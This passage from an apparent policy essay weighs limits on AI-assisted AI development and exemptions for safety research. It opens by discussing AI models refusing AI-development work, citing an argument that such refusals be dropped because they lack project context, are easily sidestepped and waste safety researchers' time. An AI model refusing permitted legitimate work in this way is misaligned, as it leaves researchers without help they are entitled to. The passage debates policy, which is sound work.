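Others draw the opposite conclusion, that there should be no limit if nobody can separate safety research from capability research. Willison (2026) wrote that it would be much better if Anthropic dropped its refusals for AI development altogether. The case against these refusals is fairly good, because they are made without information about the whole project, a blocked company can use another developer's model, and safety researchers lose time.

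The case is weaker when a law covers every developer and lets inspectors see whole projects. Exemption decisions would still sometimes be wrong, but safety research uses so little computing power that a government could grant exemptions generously, as long as inspectors caught most of the projects falsely labelled as safety research.

Whether the remaining errors justify abandoning the limit depends on how dangerous one thinks AI-assisted AI development is. Someone who expects gradual progress has little reason to accept even modest damage to safety research, while someone who expects a runaway cycle within a year or two could accept a great deal, but would also have the most reason to keep alignment researchers working. On either view, it would be a mistake to put the limit into effect before testing the exemption. A government could test it by having companies submit real projects for classification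 before the limit is in force, then counting how many safety projects the limit would have stopped.
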